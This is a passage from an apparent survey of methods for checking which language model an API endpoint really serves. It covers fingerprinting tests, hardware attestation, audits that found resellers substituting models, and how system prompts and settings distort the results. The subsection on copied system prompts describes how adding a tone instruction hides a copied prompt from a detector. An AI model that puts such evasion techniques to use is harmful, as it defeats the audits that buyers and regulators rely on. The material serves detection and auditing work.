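The objection about cost has weakened the most since 2025. A 200-request audit with API-TAIL cost at most 16 cents in API charges. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) goes further by finding prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest score. The tied tokens each appear half the time, but if a small change to the weights raises one score by 0.01, that token appears 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.01. A few one-token answers can therefore expose the change. The method monitored 131 endpoints from 34 providers at a thirtieth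 of the cost of the best alternatives that also use only text. However, it compares an endpoint with its own past, so it can't show that the endpoint was serving the claimed model to begin with.

A host may treat tests differently from ordinary traffic, and the main defence is to ask questions that look ordinary. The rank-based test and API-TAIL both use questions that customers really ask. Bruckner's questions look less natural when sent in bulk, but a tester can reword or translate them, and a host that imitated the claimed model on every possible version would nearly have to run that model. This defence is plausible but largely untested. Zhu and colleagues did not check whether a host could spot their test, and Bruckner did not measure whether rewording changes the answers. Parikh found that a request for JSON changed about half of models' unusual answers, which suggests that the tester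 would need a new reference profile for each wording.

Sending more requests helps detect partial substitution, but small shares remain hard to detect. When 10% of short Qwen answers came from the previous release, doubling the requests from 200 to 400 raised API-TAIL's power from 33% to 62%. At 5% substitution, power rose only from 9% to 17%. Cai and colleagues' argument therefore still holds for small shares of a similar model and for 8-bit copies. It is much weaker when a host replaces a model entirely with one from another family, which several cheap tests detect almost every time.

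### Attestation by trusted hardware

Cai and colleagues recommend checking the machine that runs the model instead of the model's answers. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, which protects a program and its memory from outside access, even by the machine's owner. To run a language model this way, the host needs this protection on both the processor and the graphics chip, for example through Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing.

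When the protected machine starts, its processor calculates a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short number that changes if any part of a file changes. The software then calculates a hash of the model's weights before loading them. The processor puts its measurements and the program's public encryption key into an attestation report, then signs the report with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. The buyer checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones and encrypts the request so that only the measured program can read it.

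A valid report shows that a particular program, set to load a particular file of weights, received the request. This is direct evidence about the model, whereas the statistical tests rely on the distribution of answers. The report also detects the 8-bit copy that those tests miss, because the compressed file has a different hash.

For an open-weight model, anyone can download the official file and calculate the expected hash. Buyers of a private model can only confirm that the hash hasn't changed or that it matches one the developer has published, so they have to trust the developer about what the file contains. The serving program also has to be open to inspection, because buyers can't learn what it does from its hash. The report covers the system prompt and temperature only if the measured program fixes them. The scheme also depends on the chips being secure and the manufacturers being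 honest.

The protection slows the model down. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips, with smaller losses for longer inputs and more simultaneous requests. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai. An 8% loss raises the hardware cost of each token by about 9%, and a 40% loss raises it by about 67%. The slowdown comes from copying data between protected and unprotected memory. Attestation itself adds almost no slowdown. In tests of *EnclaveX* (2026), a system that adds attestation to a protected virtual machine, a Llama model ran as fast as it did in the protected machine alone.

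Cryptographic proofs can also show that a computation was done correctly, without special chips, but they are far too slow for large models. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove that a small image-recognition network had computed one prediction correctly.

Attestation requires the host's cooperation, whereas a buyer can run the statistical tests on any endpoint. Attestation can also fail if the buyer goes through a reseller. A reseller that decrypts the request can send it to a different model, so even a genuine report from an honest host doesn't prove which model answered.

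## What audits of commercial APIs have found

Unofficial resellers sell access to models, often at a discount, in countries where companies such as OpenAI and Google don't offer them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., March 2026), the first systematic audit of these resellers, reported that nearly half of the endpoints it tested failed. The share flagged in other audits ranges from 4% to 93%, largely because the audits covered different sellers and defined failure differently.

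### Unofficial resellers

The CISPA team looked for resellers in published research code. Among papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that called a language-model API, and 21 of these used an unofficial reseller. They searched GitHub for other code containing those resellers' addresses, which led them to more resellers, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. In total, they identified 17 resellers used in 187 papers. Only two named a company as their operator.

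Between September and December 2025, the team tested three popular resellers, labelled A, E and H. Each sold the same eight models, which gave 24 endpoints. The team added newer models to LLMmap's reference profiles and matched each endpoint's answers to the closest profile. An endpoint failed if that profile belonged to a model other than the one advertised. All eight models passed when the team queried them through their developers' own APIs.

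| Advertised model | Closest profile, reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | As advertised | Qwen2.5 7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | GLM-4 9B | As advertised |
| GPT-5 mini | As advertised | As advertised | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | As advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | As advertised | As advertised | As advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As advertised | As advertised | As advertised |
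| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | As advertised | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As advertised | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed. The team reports that another three (12.5%) matched the right profile but were unusually far from it, meaning more than 1.2 times the official API's distance. But five endpoints exceed that limit in the team's published distances.

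The team also ran standard tests on the endpoints, and some results support the fingerprint matches. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, reseller A's DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 38.89 percentage points below the official API. LLMmap had matched this endpoint to DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without reasoning first.

The largest accuracy gap was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though all three resellers passed the fingerprint test for this model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model answered 83.82% correctly through Google's API and about 37% through each reseller. On legal questions, the resellers scored 40 to 43 points lower than Google's API. The resellers' MedQA scores were within one point of each other, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier. The team itself suggests wrong settings, shortened inputs or hidden changes to the prompt.

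Across all 24 endpoints, a failed fingerprint made almost no difference to the expected drop in accuracy after adjusting for price and other factors. With Gemini 2.5 Flash excluded, a failed fingerprint was associated with a drop about 7.7 points larger, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A failed fingerprint shows that an endpoint's answers were closer to another model's profile than to the advertised model's. Random errors are unlikely to explain eleven failures. When the team tested LLMmap on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly failed 3% of the honest ones, and at that rate they would expect less than one false failure among 24 endpoints. But they did not test honest endpoints with hidden prompts or altered settings, so the 3% doesn't cover everything an honest reseller might do.

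An endpoint that fails a fingerprint check also isn't necessarily running the closest match. LLMmap matched GPT-5 at resellers A and E to GLM-4 9B, a small open-weight model from 2024. However, their accuracy on AIME fell only moderately, and such a small, old model should do far worse than GPT-5 at competition mathematics. Something was probably different at these endpoints, since Model Equality Testing also distinguished their answers from official GPT-5's. The actual substitute may have been missing from LLMmap's list.

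Some of the failures are hard to explain as fraud. Reseller E charged 7 cents per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash but returned answers that matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Google charged 30 cents. Reseller A sold DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat as "deepseek-v3.2-thinking" and "deepseek-v3.2", which suggests they are one model with reasoning switched on and off. A customer who paid for reasoning and didn't get it has reason to complain, but may still have been served the right weights.

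A later audit found similar problems with newer models. In *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually got right and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared each reseller's share of correct answers with the official API's.

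They flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that did not. If price made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that cheap resellers are worse. The CISPA team had found no relationship between price and accuracy. But some resellers scored too far below the official API for the difference to be noise. One reseller's Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API.

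Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of reseller and model. Five combinations were no longer flagged, and two were flagged for the first time. Six resellers had at least one flag in both rounds. One reseller's GPT-6 Astra matched the official version in the first round but scored 25 points below it in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. The reseller may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model.

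The study does not name the models behind the flagged endpoints, because hidden prompts and other changes can also lower accuracy. An endpoint that passes the test may still be using another model for some requests. The test flagged only 4% of simulated cases in which the cheaper GPT-6 Luna answered a quarter of the requests for Astra.

### Parikh's audit of OpenRouter

In October 2026 Parikh audited companies that run open-weight models and offer them through OpenRouter. OpenRouter normally chooses the host for each request, but a customer can specify one. Parikh did this for 104 endpoints of 14 models, asking each the 96 one-word questions four times. Four endpoints returned no data, and four others advertised a model for which Parikh had no adequate profile, which left 96 endpoints of 13 models. The audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20, or about seven cents per endpoint.

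Parikh analysed the answers with the identification method described earlier, which finds the most likely of 94 candidate models, and with a peer test. The peer test used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each endpoint's answers with the pooled answers from the same model's other hosts. Parikh judged the differences by shuffling the answers, as in Model Equality Testing.

The identification method matched 92 of the 96 endpoints to the model they advertised. The peer test flagged 22 endpoints, including the four that did not match. The other 18 gave answers that differed from their peers' but still fitted the advertised model better than any other candidate. Differences in reasoning mode are one likely cause. Of the 15 endpoints that advertised DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on at least 99% of calls, three never did, and one did on 38%.

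Four days later, Parikh queried the exceptions again, with and without a one-line system prompt. None matched its advertised model in any run.

| Advertised model | Closest match in the audit | Four days later | With a system prompt | Margin in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 31B | −7.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral Small 2603 | −2.4 |
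| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | −0.25 |

The margin is the advertised model's score minus the best score of any other model, in nats per question. For the 92 endpoints that matched, the median margin was +1.6 and the lowest was +0.12.

### The four exceptions

The endpoint advertised as Llama 4 Maverick is the only clear substitution. Its answers were so unlike Maverick's that Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. When Parikh asked for its name and maker, two of three answers gave Gemma 4 and Google DeepMind, while Maverick on two other hosts always gave Llama and Meta. Models often misidentify themselves, so this would be weak evidence alone. But the endpoint's billed token counts, described earlier, also matched Gemma 4's exactly, and a hidden prompt would not explain that match.

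Customers who requested Maverick could receive Gemma even if they had not chosen this host. On the day of the audit, four of ten ordinary requests for Maverick returned the same token counts as this endpoint.

Parikh reported the finding to the host and to OpenRouter on 14 October. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter found Parikh's requests in its records and reproduced the counts on 15 October. By 20 October the site no longer listed the endpoint. Parikh gives no reason for the removal, and the evidence can't show whether the host substituted the model deliberately or by mistake.

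The Kimi K2.5 endpoint was probably serving the right weights with reasoning switched off. Its answers best matched Kimi K2, an earlier version that does not reason before answering. They had a median length of three tokens and contained no reasoning, while other hosts' copies of K2.5 reasoned on every call. Parikh therefore switched off reasoning at the other hosts. The three that returned usable answers then also matched Kimi K2 best, with K2.5 second.

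This result fits equally well with a host running K2.5 with reasoning off and a host running the older K2 under the newer name, because both give the same one-word answers. Parikh suggests profiling such models separately with reasoning on and off, but this would help only if K2.5 without reasoning differs measurably from K2.

Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 did not match the model, although the three other hosts' endpoints did. Mistral could have been serving a newer release under the old name, or the advertised weights with a short hidden prompt, since it billed 12 more tokens per message than the other hosts. The case remains unresolved, and the token counts can't settle it because Mistral's API bills the same number for both releases.

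DeepSeek V4 Flash was nearly a match. Its margin was about as far below zero as the weakest matches were above it, and its closest match changed from Qwen to Grok between runs, so neither name is reliable. It also behaved oddly, using 2,100 to 3,800 tokens of reasoning on simple questions about the date and its instructions, compared with 42 to 485 at another host that billed for the same amount of added text. Its reasoning included the line "You are a large language model, trained by Google" and a discussion of whether it could call itself Gemma.

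However, the endpoint's final answers named DeepSeek, and its token counts were consistent with DeepSeek's tokenizer. Parikh thinks the evidence suggests that the host was not running DeepSeek's weights, but is too weak to show what it was running.

### Why the rates differ so widely

Parikh's audit confirmed one substitution among 96 endpoints, and the CISPA team reported eleven failures among 24. Comparisons between hosts of the same model flagged 23% to 93% of cases.

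| Study | What the study tested | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh, identification | Open-weight hosts on OpenRouter | Closest profile is another model's | 4 of 96 endpoints (4%) |
| Parikh, peer test | The same hosts | Answers differ from other hosts' | 22 of 96 endpoints (23%) |
| Bruckner | Pairs of hosts on OpenRouter | Further apart than the closest 5% of different models | 10 of 34 pairs (29%) |
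| Gao and colleagues | Hosts of Llama models | Answers differ from Meta's weights | 11 of 31 endpoints (35%) |
| Wu and colleagues, first round | Resellers | Accuracy differs from the official API | 14 of 36 combinations (39%) |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | Three unofficial resellers | Closest profile is another model's | 11 of 24 endpoints (46%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, IRIS | Pairs of hosts on OpenRouter | A classifier can tell the hosts apart | 14 of 15 pairs (93%) |

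Part of the difference comes from the sellers' incentives. A reseller of GPT-5 pays OpenAI for every answer, so it can save most of that cost by using a small open-weight model instead. A company that hosts Llama can download the right weights for free, so a smaller model would save it only some computing power. OpenRouter's customers can also compare several hosts of the same model. None of the samples is random, however. The CISPA team chose three popular resellers with a full range of models, so 46% is not an estimate for the whole market.

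The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. Parikh's two methods used the same answers from the same endpoints, but one flagged 4% and the other 23%. A test for identical distributions can fail an honest host that adds a system prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentProv* that Model Equality Testing rejected unchanged models 67% of the time when such prompts were added, and the rank-based test 53%. Identification can instead miss compression, because a compressed copy usually still resembles its own model more than any other. Parikh's 92 matches include many endpoints with declared 8-bit or 4-bit weights.

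Responses from two hosts may differ even when both serve the model they advertise. The largest divergence Bruckner found between hosts of the same model was 0.716, for Llama 3.2 3B on Cloudflare and Parasail, compared with a median of 0.463 between different models. GPT-4 from OpenAI and from Microsoft's Azure differed by 0.392, and substitution is an unlikely explanation because Microsoft sells GPT-4 under an agreement with OpenAI. Bruckner lists updated weights, authorised quantization and caching as possible innocent causes.

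The IRIS study, by Zhang and colleagues (a separate team from CISPA's), compared hosts of three open-weight models. The team asked each host 80 times for each of two kinds of random sequence and trained a classifier to tell the hosts apart. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The classifier scored 0.97 on a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of DeepSeek V3. It scored 1.00 on two hosts that both advertised 8-bit copies of Mistral Nemo, so their declared precision doesn't explain the difference. The only pair it couldn't separate was two 16-bit copies of Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.53.

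The count of 14 out of 15 is probably slightly high, because the study used whichever kind of sequence separated each pair better. That gives each pair two chances to show a difference, but two tests at a 5% false-alarm rate would flag only one or two of 15 pairs of identical endpoints. Counting pairs also exaggerates the effect of a single unusual host. If one of four hosts differs from the other three, half of the six pairs will differ.

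The IRIS comparison tests whether two hosts give the same answers, not whether either serves the advertised model. Its classifier could separate five of the six pairs of Llama 3.3 70B hosts, with scores of 0.67 to 0.74. Parikh later matched all nine endpoints of that model to Llama 3.3 70B by wide margins. Both results can hold because two copies can differ slightly and still both be much closer to Llama 3.3 70B than to any other model.

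Errors in the reference profiles can also hide a real substitution or suggest one that didn't happen. Parikh built the profiles through OpenRouter's normal routing, so they could include answers from the endpoints that later failed. Parikh estimated that these endpoints supplied 0.5% of the answers in Maverick's profile, 2% in Kimi K2.5's, 10% in DeepSeek V4 Flash's and 17% in Mistral Small 3.2's. If Parikh had collected Maverick's profile on the day of the audit, when four of ten ordinary requests reached the Gemma endpoint, about 40% of the profile might have come from Gemma, and the Gemma endpoint would have matched it much more closely.

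To check the results, Parikh made new profiles from other hosts that had matched the advertised model, leaving out the endpoint under test. The four endpoints that had not matched their advertised models still did not match. Of the 91 matching endpoints that Parikh could retest this way, 90 matched again. The other, an endpoint for GLM 4.7, matched Qwen 3.7 Plus slightly better.

The peer test has the same problem, and it gets worse when few hosts offer a model. Only three endpoints were advertised as Maverick, so the test compared each of the two that actually served it with a pool that was about half Gemma, and it flagged both.

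The new profiles can't reveal a substitution that every host shares, because Parikh chose the replacement hosts by checking them against the old profiles. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by running Meta's published weights themselves. The two audits of resellers used the developers' own APIs as the reference, which is the only option for a private model. But a developer's API can be a poor reference for an open-weight model. A tester who trusted Mistral's endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 could have failed the three other hosts, even though their answers matched the advertised model in Parikh's audit.

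## How system prompts and serving settings change the answers

A host can run exactly the weights it advertises and still fail a comparison with the reference, because a language model computes the probability of each token from all the text before it. That text includes any system prompt. If a tester sends question *x* to a reference copy with no system prompt, and to an endpoint with a hidden prompt *s*, the two sets of answers come from

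*P*(*y* | *x*) and *P*(*y* | *s*, *x*).

The same weights can produce different distributions of answers under different system prompts or serving settings. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists system prompts among the factors that can make behavioural fingerprints less reliable, along with random sampling, refusal policies and prompt filters.

A small change in the scores has the most effect when the model doesn't strongly favor one answer. Suppose a model has only two answers to "Name a cheese", gouda and cheddar, and a system prompt raises gouda's score by 1 relative to cheddar's. At a temperature of 1, gouda's probability rises from 50% to 73% if the two answers were equally likely, but only from 95% to 98% if gouda was already strongly favored. For a small change δ in the score, a probability *p* changes by about δ × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest when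 *p* is one half. Strongly favored answers should therefore survive most system prompts, although a prompt written for a Dutch cheese shop could change the scores by much more than 1.

Parikh measured the effect on 14 models, using 31 of the one-word questions. Each model answered with no system prompt, with a generic one and with an invented persona. Parikh then looked for the closest match to each set of answers among all 94 profiles, for which Parikh had added no system prompt.

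| Answers collected | No system prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, twice each | 66% | 60% | 56% |
| 20 questions, twice each | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 31 questions, twice each | 98% | 89% | 86% |
| 31 questions, four times each | 100% | 94% | 91% |

The generic prompt lowered identification accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and the persona lowered it by 9 to 16. Collecting more answers recovered much of the loss, but it also made models without a system prompt easier to identify, so a gap remained. With only 14 models, misidentifying one of them every time lowers accuracy by about 7 points. The result was similar in the audit of OpenRouter, where Parikh sent the generic prompt to the other hosts of the four models with a mismatched endpoint. Of the 22 hosts that returned answers, 21 still matched the advertised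 model.

Neither of these prompts gives the model a task. The longer prompts from real services that Li and colleagues used lowered LLMmap's accuracy much more, even though it was trained with many system prompts.

### A tone instruction that hides a copied prompt

One added sentence had a much larger effect in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026; not the Chen who compared token counts). The goal was to detect copied system prompts, since a company that has written a valuable prompt may suspect that a competitor has extracted it and put it in a rival product.

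The prompt's owner asks both services the same questions, three times each. An embedding model turns the answers into lists of numbers, and the owner averages the three lists for each question. The owner also collects answers under an unrelated prompt from the same field, then calculates for each question

gap = similarity(original, suspect) − similarity(original, unrelated).

A positive gap suggests a copy. Chen and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a question put to a copy gives a larger gap than one put to an unrelated prompt. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

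The researchers then tried to hide the copy by adding a short instruction in front of it. The original and the copy both ran on Claude and answered questions from two standard tests. MMLU covers general knowledge, and MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another.

| Instruction added to the copy | AUC on MMLU | AUC on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.855 | 0.978 |
| Reason step by step | 0.792 | 0.958 |
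| Use a formal academic tone | 0.863 | 0.547 |
| Random padding | 0.838 | 0.771 |

The tone instruction reduced detection on MNLI almost to chance, whereas Parikh's persona caused a drop of at most 16 points, mainly because the two studies were trying to detect different things. Chen and colleagues kept the model the same and looked for the effect of the prompt, so an instruction that overrides the prompt's style removes the evidence they need. Parikh tried to identify the model, which can remain detectable even when a new tone hides the effect of an earlier prompt.

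The two figures are also based on different amounts of evidence. The AUC of 0.547 is for single questions, while Parikh combined 20 to 124 answers. The form of the answers probably matters too, since a formal tone can change every sentence of a short explanation but can change little in a one-word answer such as "heron". Parikh did not try a tone instruction, so its effect on one-word answers is unknown. The attack by Chen and colleagues worked on only one of the two tests, and they tried it on only one model family.

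The same study also found that both the prompt and the model affect the answers. The choice of prompt explained an average of 24.4% of the variation in similarity, ranging from 1.7% on MMLU to 42.9% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that models solve in many different styles. But moving a copied prompt to another company's model lowered the average AUC from 0.876 to 0.725. Rewording the prompt did little to hide it, as the AUC on six tests stayed at 0.889 or higher even after a complete rewrite.

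### Tests that reject unchanged models

System prompts cause more trouble for tests of identical distributions than for identification. Wang and colleagues took five small open-weight models and changed only the system message. They compared each model's answers before and after the change, so every rejection was a false alarm.

| System message | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | LLMmap, adapted | AgentProv |
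|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three | 67% | 53% | 20% | 7% |

A single space made Model Equality Testing reject three of the five models. With 15 trials per test, these percentages are rough, and AgentProv's true rate could plausibly be as high as 32%. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second experiment, where they gave six models (two of them with 7 or 8 billion weights) a paragraph of safety instructions. Model Equality Testing rejected four, the rank-based test rejected all six and AgentProv rejected none.

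AgentProv, Wang and colleagues' own method, compares which tools models pick rather than how they word their answers. Many models can call tools, which are functions that a program offers them, such as one that adds an event to a calendar. AgentProv gives the model a request such as "Schedule a team sync for Thursday at 2pm" and four tools with different names and identical descriptions. It records the model's pick 50 times in each of 20 situations and compares how often each tool is picked with the results from a reference copy. Suppose that in one situation the reference picks one tool 60% of the time and another 40%, while the endpoint picks them 20% and 80% of the time. The squared differences add up to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. AgentProv adds these sums across the situations and tests the total by shuffling, as Model Equality Testing does.

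A polite or formal system prompt changes how a model writes but should have little effect on which calendar tool it chooses. These choices still differ between models, and AgentProv used them to tell apart all 630 pairs formed from 36 open-weight models. It also matched nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter to OpenAI's own versions.

AgentProv raised false alarms for two of six models when software-agent instructions told them to make one well-formed call from a fixed list of tools. It also detects substitution only when another model answers a large share of the requests. The test rejected the endpoint when GPT-4o mini answered 60% of the requests for GPT-4o, but the endpoint passed at 50%.

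### What the bill shows

Wang and colleagues used billed input tokens to look for hidden text at 75 OpenRouter endpoints for open-weight models. They put each test message through the model's official chat template, counted the tokens and compared the count with the number billed. The two counts differed at 44% of the endpoints.

Only nine endpoints billed the same number of extra tokens for every message, as would happen with a fixed hidden system prompt. For five of those the surplus was one token, and the largest was 25, for Llama 3.2 3B. Other endpoints billed fewer tokens than expected, or the difference varied with the message or from one call to the next, so the 44% is not the share of endpoints with hidden system prompts.

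Some of the extra tokens may come from the official template. Newer Llama templates insert lines with the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff. Wang and colleagues excluded such lines from their count because hosts may leave them out, so a host that kept them would appear to have added text. This could explain the 25 extra tokens on Llama 3.2 3B, and perhaps the same surplus that Parikh found at three endpoints for Llama 3.3 70B.

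Wang and colleagues ran the three tests on five endpoints that billed extra tokens and four that didn't. Model Equality Testing rejected all five endpoints with extra tokens and three of the four without. The rank-based test rejected four of the five and three of the four, and AgentProv rejected one in each group. Nobody outside the hosts knows what these endpoints were running, but hidden prompts can't fully explain the rejections if the tests reject endpoints without extra tokens nearly as often. Lower precision is another possible cause.

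Parikh compared hosts of the same model with each other instead of with a template. Of 95 endpoints with at least one other host for comparison, 19 billed for more text than was usual for their model, and 15 of those 19 still matched the model they advertised. Extra text is therefore fairly common, but the model can usually still be identified.

If every message has the same number of extra tokens, the endpoint is probably adding fixed hidden text. The tester can learn more by sending their own system prompt. At the Kimi K2.5 endpoint, this cut the extra tokens from 19 to 1, which suggests that the tester's prompt replaced a default one. At the mismatched DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint, all 79 extra tokens remained. If the replacement works, the tester can compare the endpoint with the reference copy using the same prompt for both.

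Developers also add text to the prompts of their own models. The 1,247 tokens billed for Grok 4.7, mentioned earlier, were 1,235 more than for GPT-4o, and this difference stayed the same for every message Parikh sent. From the second call on, 1,152 of the tokens came from a cache, which stores the server's work on text it has already processed, so at least that much of the prefix was identical each time. The same question was counted as 243 tokens on Writer's Palmyra X5, 211 on Grok 4.5 and 4.6, and 181 on MiniMax M3. These counts show only the length of the added text. Parikh made all these calls through OpenRouter, so it is unclear which company added the text.

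Five models could give the date even though they were billed for a normal number of tokens. Four of them were GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models were billed for the same 11 tokens but could not give the date. The first four may have received it in a line of text that OpenAI doesn't charge for. The number of billed tokens is therefore only a lower limit on how much text the host has added.

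### Identifying the configuration

A system prompt can make a safe model behave harmfully, so a regulator may want to detect the same differences in prompts and settings that make the weights harder to identify. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) treat each combination of weights, precision, temperature and system prompt as a separate "instance". They built 237 instances from 25 open-weight models.

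FLIPS prompts an instance for 500 random symbols drawn from a pair such as "car" and "sun", then converts the answer to zeros and ones. It calculates statistics such as how often the symbol changes and the length of the longest run. Many of these come from a set of tests for random-number generators published by NIST, the US standards agency. A classifier trained on 300 sequences per instance then combines the evidence from several new sequences.

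FLIPS identified the exact instance 60.1% of the time from eight sequences, 76.6% from 32 and 82.6% from 64. Random guessing would be right 0.4% of the time. LLMmap reached at best 33.4% after retraining on the same instances, although it had only 40 training samples per instance and at most eight queries.

The first version of *FLIPS* reported 96% accuracy from eight sequences, a figure that other papers still quote but that came from an error in the code. Some of the randomness tests return no value for certain sequences, and the code filled each gap with the average for that instance, which it had calculated before splitting the data into training and test sets. The same number then appeared in both sets, so the method could identify the instance from that number. Without the error, the original method was right only 24.6% of the time, and Richardeau and colleagues had to improve it to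 reach the current results.

FLIPS found some configurations much easier to recognise than others:

| Configuration | Correctly identified, from 32 sequences |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.4, no system prompt | 97.7% |
| Temperature 1, no system prompt | 71.5% |
| The same, with weights at 4 bits (four models) | 86.6% |
| The same, with weights at 8 bits (four models) | 60.7% |
| Temperature 1, told to be harmful | 86.2% |
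| Temperature 1, told that the user is conservative | 57.3% |
| Temperature 1, told that the user is liberal | 55.0% |

FLIPS often confused the last two prompts, which differ by a single word. It named the wrong system prompt in 16.8% of cases, but the wrong base model in only about 1%. The low error rate for base models depends on having a profile of every configuration, which someone testing commercial endpoints would not have.

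FLIPS is much less reliable when the configuration is new. When Richardeau and colleagues left 23 instances at a time out of the profiles, FLIPS flagged 41.1% of the sequence sets from those instances as unknown. Only 22.9% of its flags were correct. For 90.9% of the sets from unknown instances, the closest profile differed from the true configuration in one respect, such as the temperature. That mistake would often be harmless for someone who only wants to know the base model.

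Ordinary conversation can reveal both the model and the prompt. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had one language model converse with chatbots that used six base models and 40 system prompts, on subjects such as customer support and negotiation. After a few turns, a classifier that used word frequencies, character sequences and punctuation identified the right base model 98% of the time.

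The 98% score is high for a method that sends no unusual questions, but there were only six candidates. White and colleagues tested the classifier by cross-validation within one collection of conversations, so its training data probably included the same system prompts as the test data. The score therefore gives little indication of how well the classifier would work with a new system prompt.

In a separate experiment, White and colleagues trained a neural network to judge whether two conversations came from the same chatbot. The training pairs used 15 system prompts, and the test pairs used five others. The two chatbots in a test pair always shared a base model, so only the prompt could separate them. The AUC was 0.77 with one conversation from each chatbot, 0.83 with five and 0.94 with 50. At one threshold with 50 conversations, the network recognised 76% of matching pairs and wrongly matched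 7% of the others.

The method also worked on five real airline assistants after White and colleagues removed the airlines' names and replaced details such as destinations. The AUC was 0.87 for single excerpts and 0.93 when the network combined 50 comparisons. When another model paraphrased every reply in the laboratory conversations, the AUC fell by 0.10, but comparing ten conversations from each chatbot brought it back to 0.94. A tester could use such a method to detect that an endpoint has changed, but not to tell whether the operator changed the prompt or the model.

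### Temperature, reasoning mode and precision

Temperature changes a distribution in a predictable way. If an answer of one token has probability *p*ᵢ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 91%, 7% and 2%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original distribution is about 0.05, and it rises to 0.17 at a temperature of zero, where the model always gives the first answer. For comparison, Bruckner found a median of 0.489 between different models. Temperature never changes the order of the answers, so a tester who compares only each model's most likely answer could ignore it, but a test for identical distributions would eventually detect the change.

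Whole conversations seem to depend little on temperature. When White and colleagues varied it for one model, the AUC of their same-chatbot test was 0.914 at 0, 0.900 at 0.5 and 0.896 at 1. Long random sequences depend on temperature much more, because it affects each of several hundred choices. FLIPS rarely misidentified the temperature, even though the temperatures were only 0.2 apart.

Reasoning mode can change the favourite answer as well. The model first writes some reasoning *r*, which then becomes part of the text before its answer:

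*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *r*), added up over all possible reasoning.

A model's reasoning works like a system prompt that it writes for itself, a new one on each run. Turning reasoning on or off can change which model an endpoint matches. Kimi K2.5, for example, resembled an older model when its reasoning was off. Training a model to reason can also change it a lot. In AgentProv's comparison of tool choices, a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B was about 14 times as far from four other Qwen3 models as those four were from each other. But that version has its own weights, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of turning reasoning on or off in a single model.

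A tester can't always turn reasoning off. Bruckner asked for it to be off in every request, but some hosts ignored this. Other endpoints showed no reasoning but used 40 to 60 output tokens for a one-word answer, which suggests that the model reasoned first without showing it. Bruckner excluded both kinds of endpoint. The output token count is therefore worth checking before a tester compares an endpoint with a profile.

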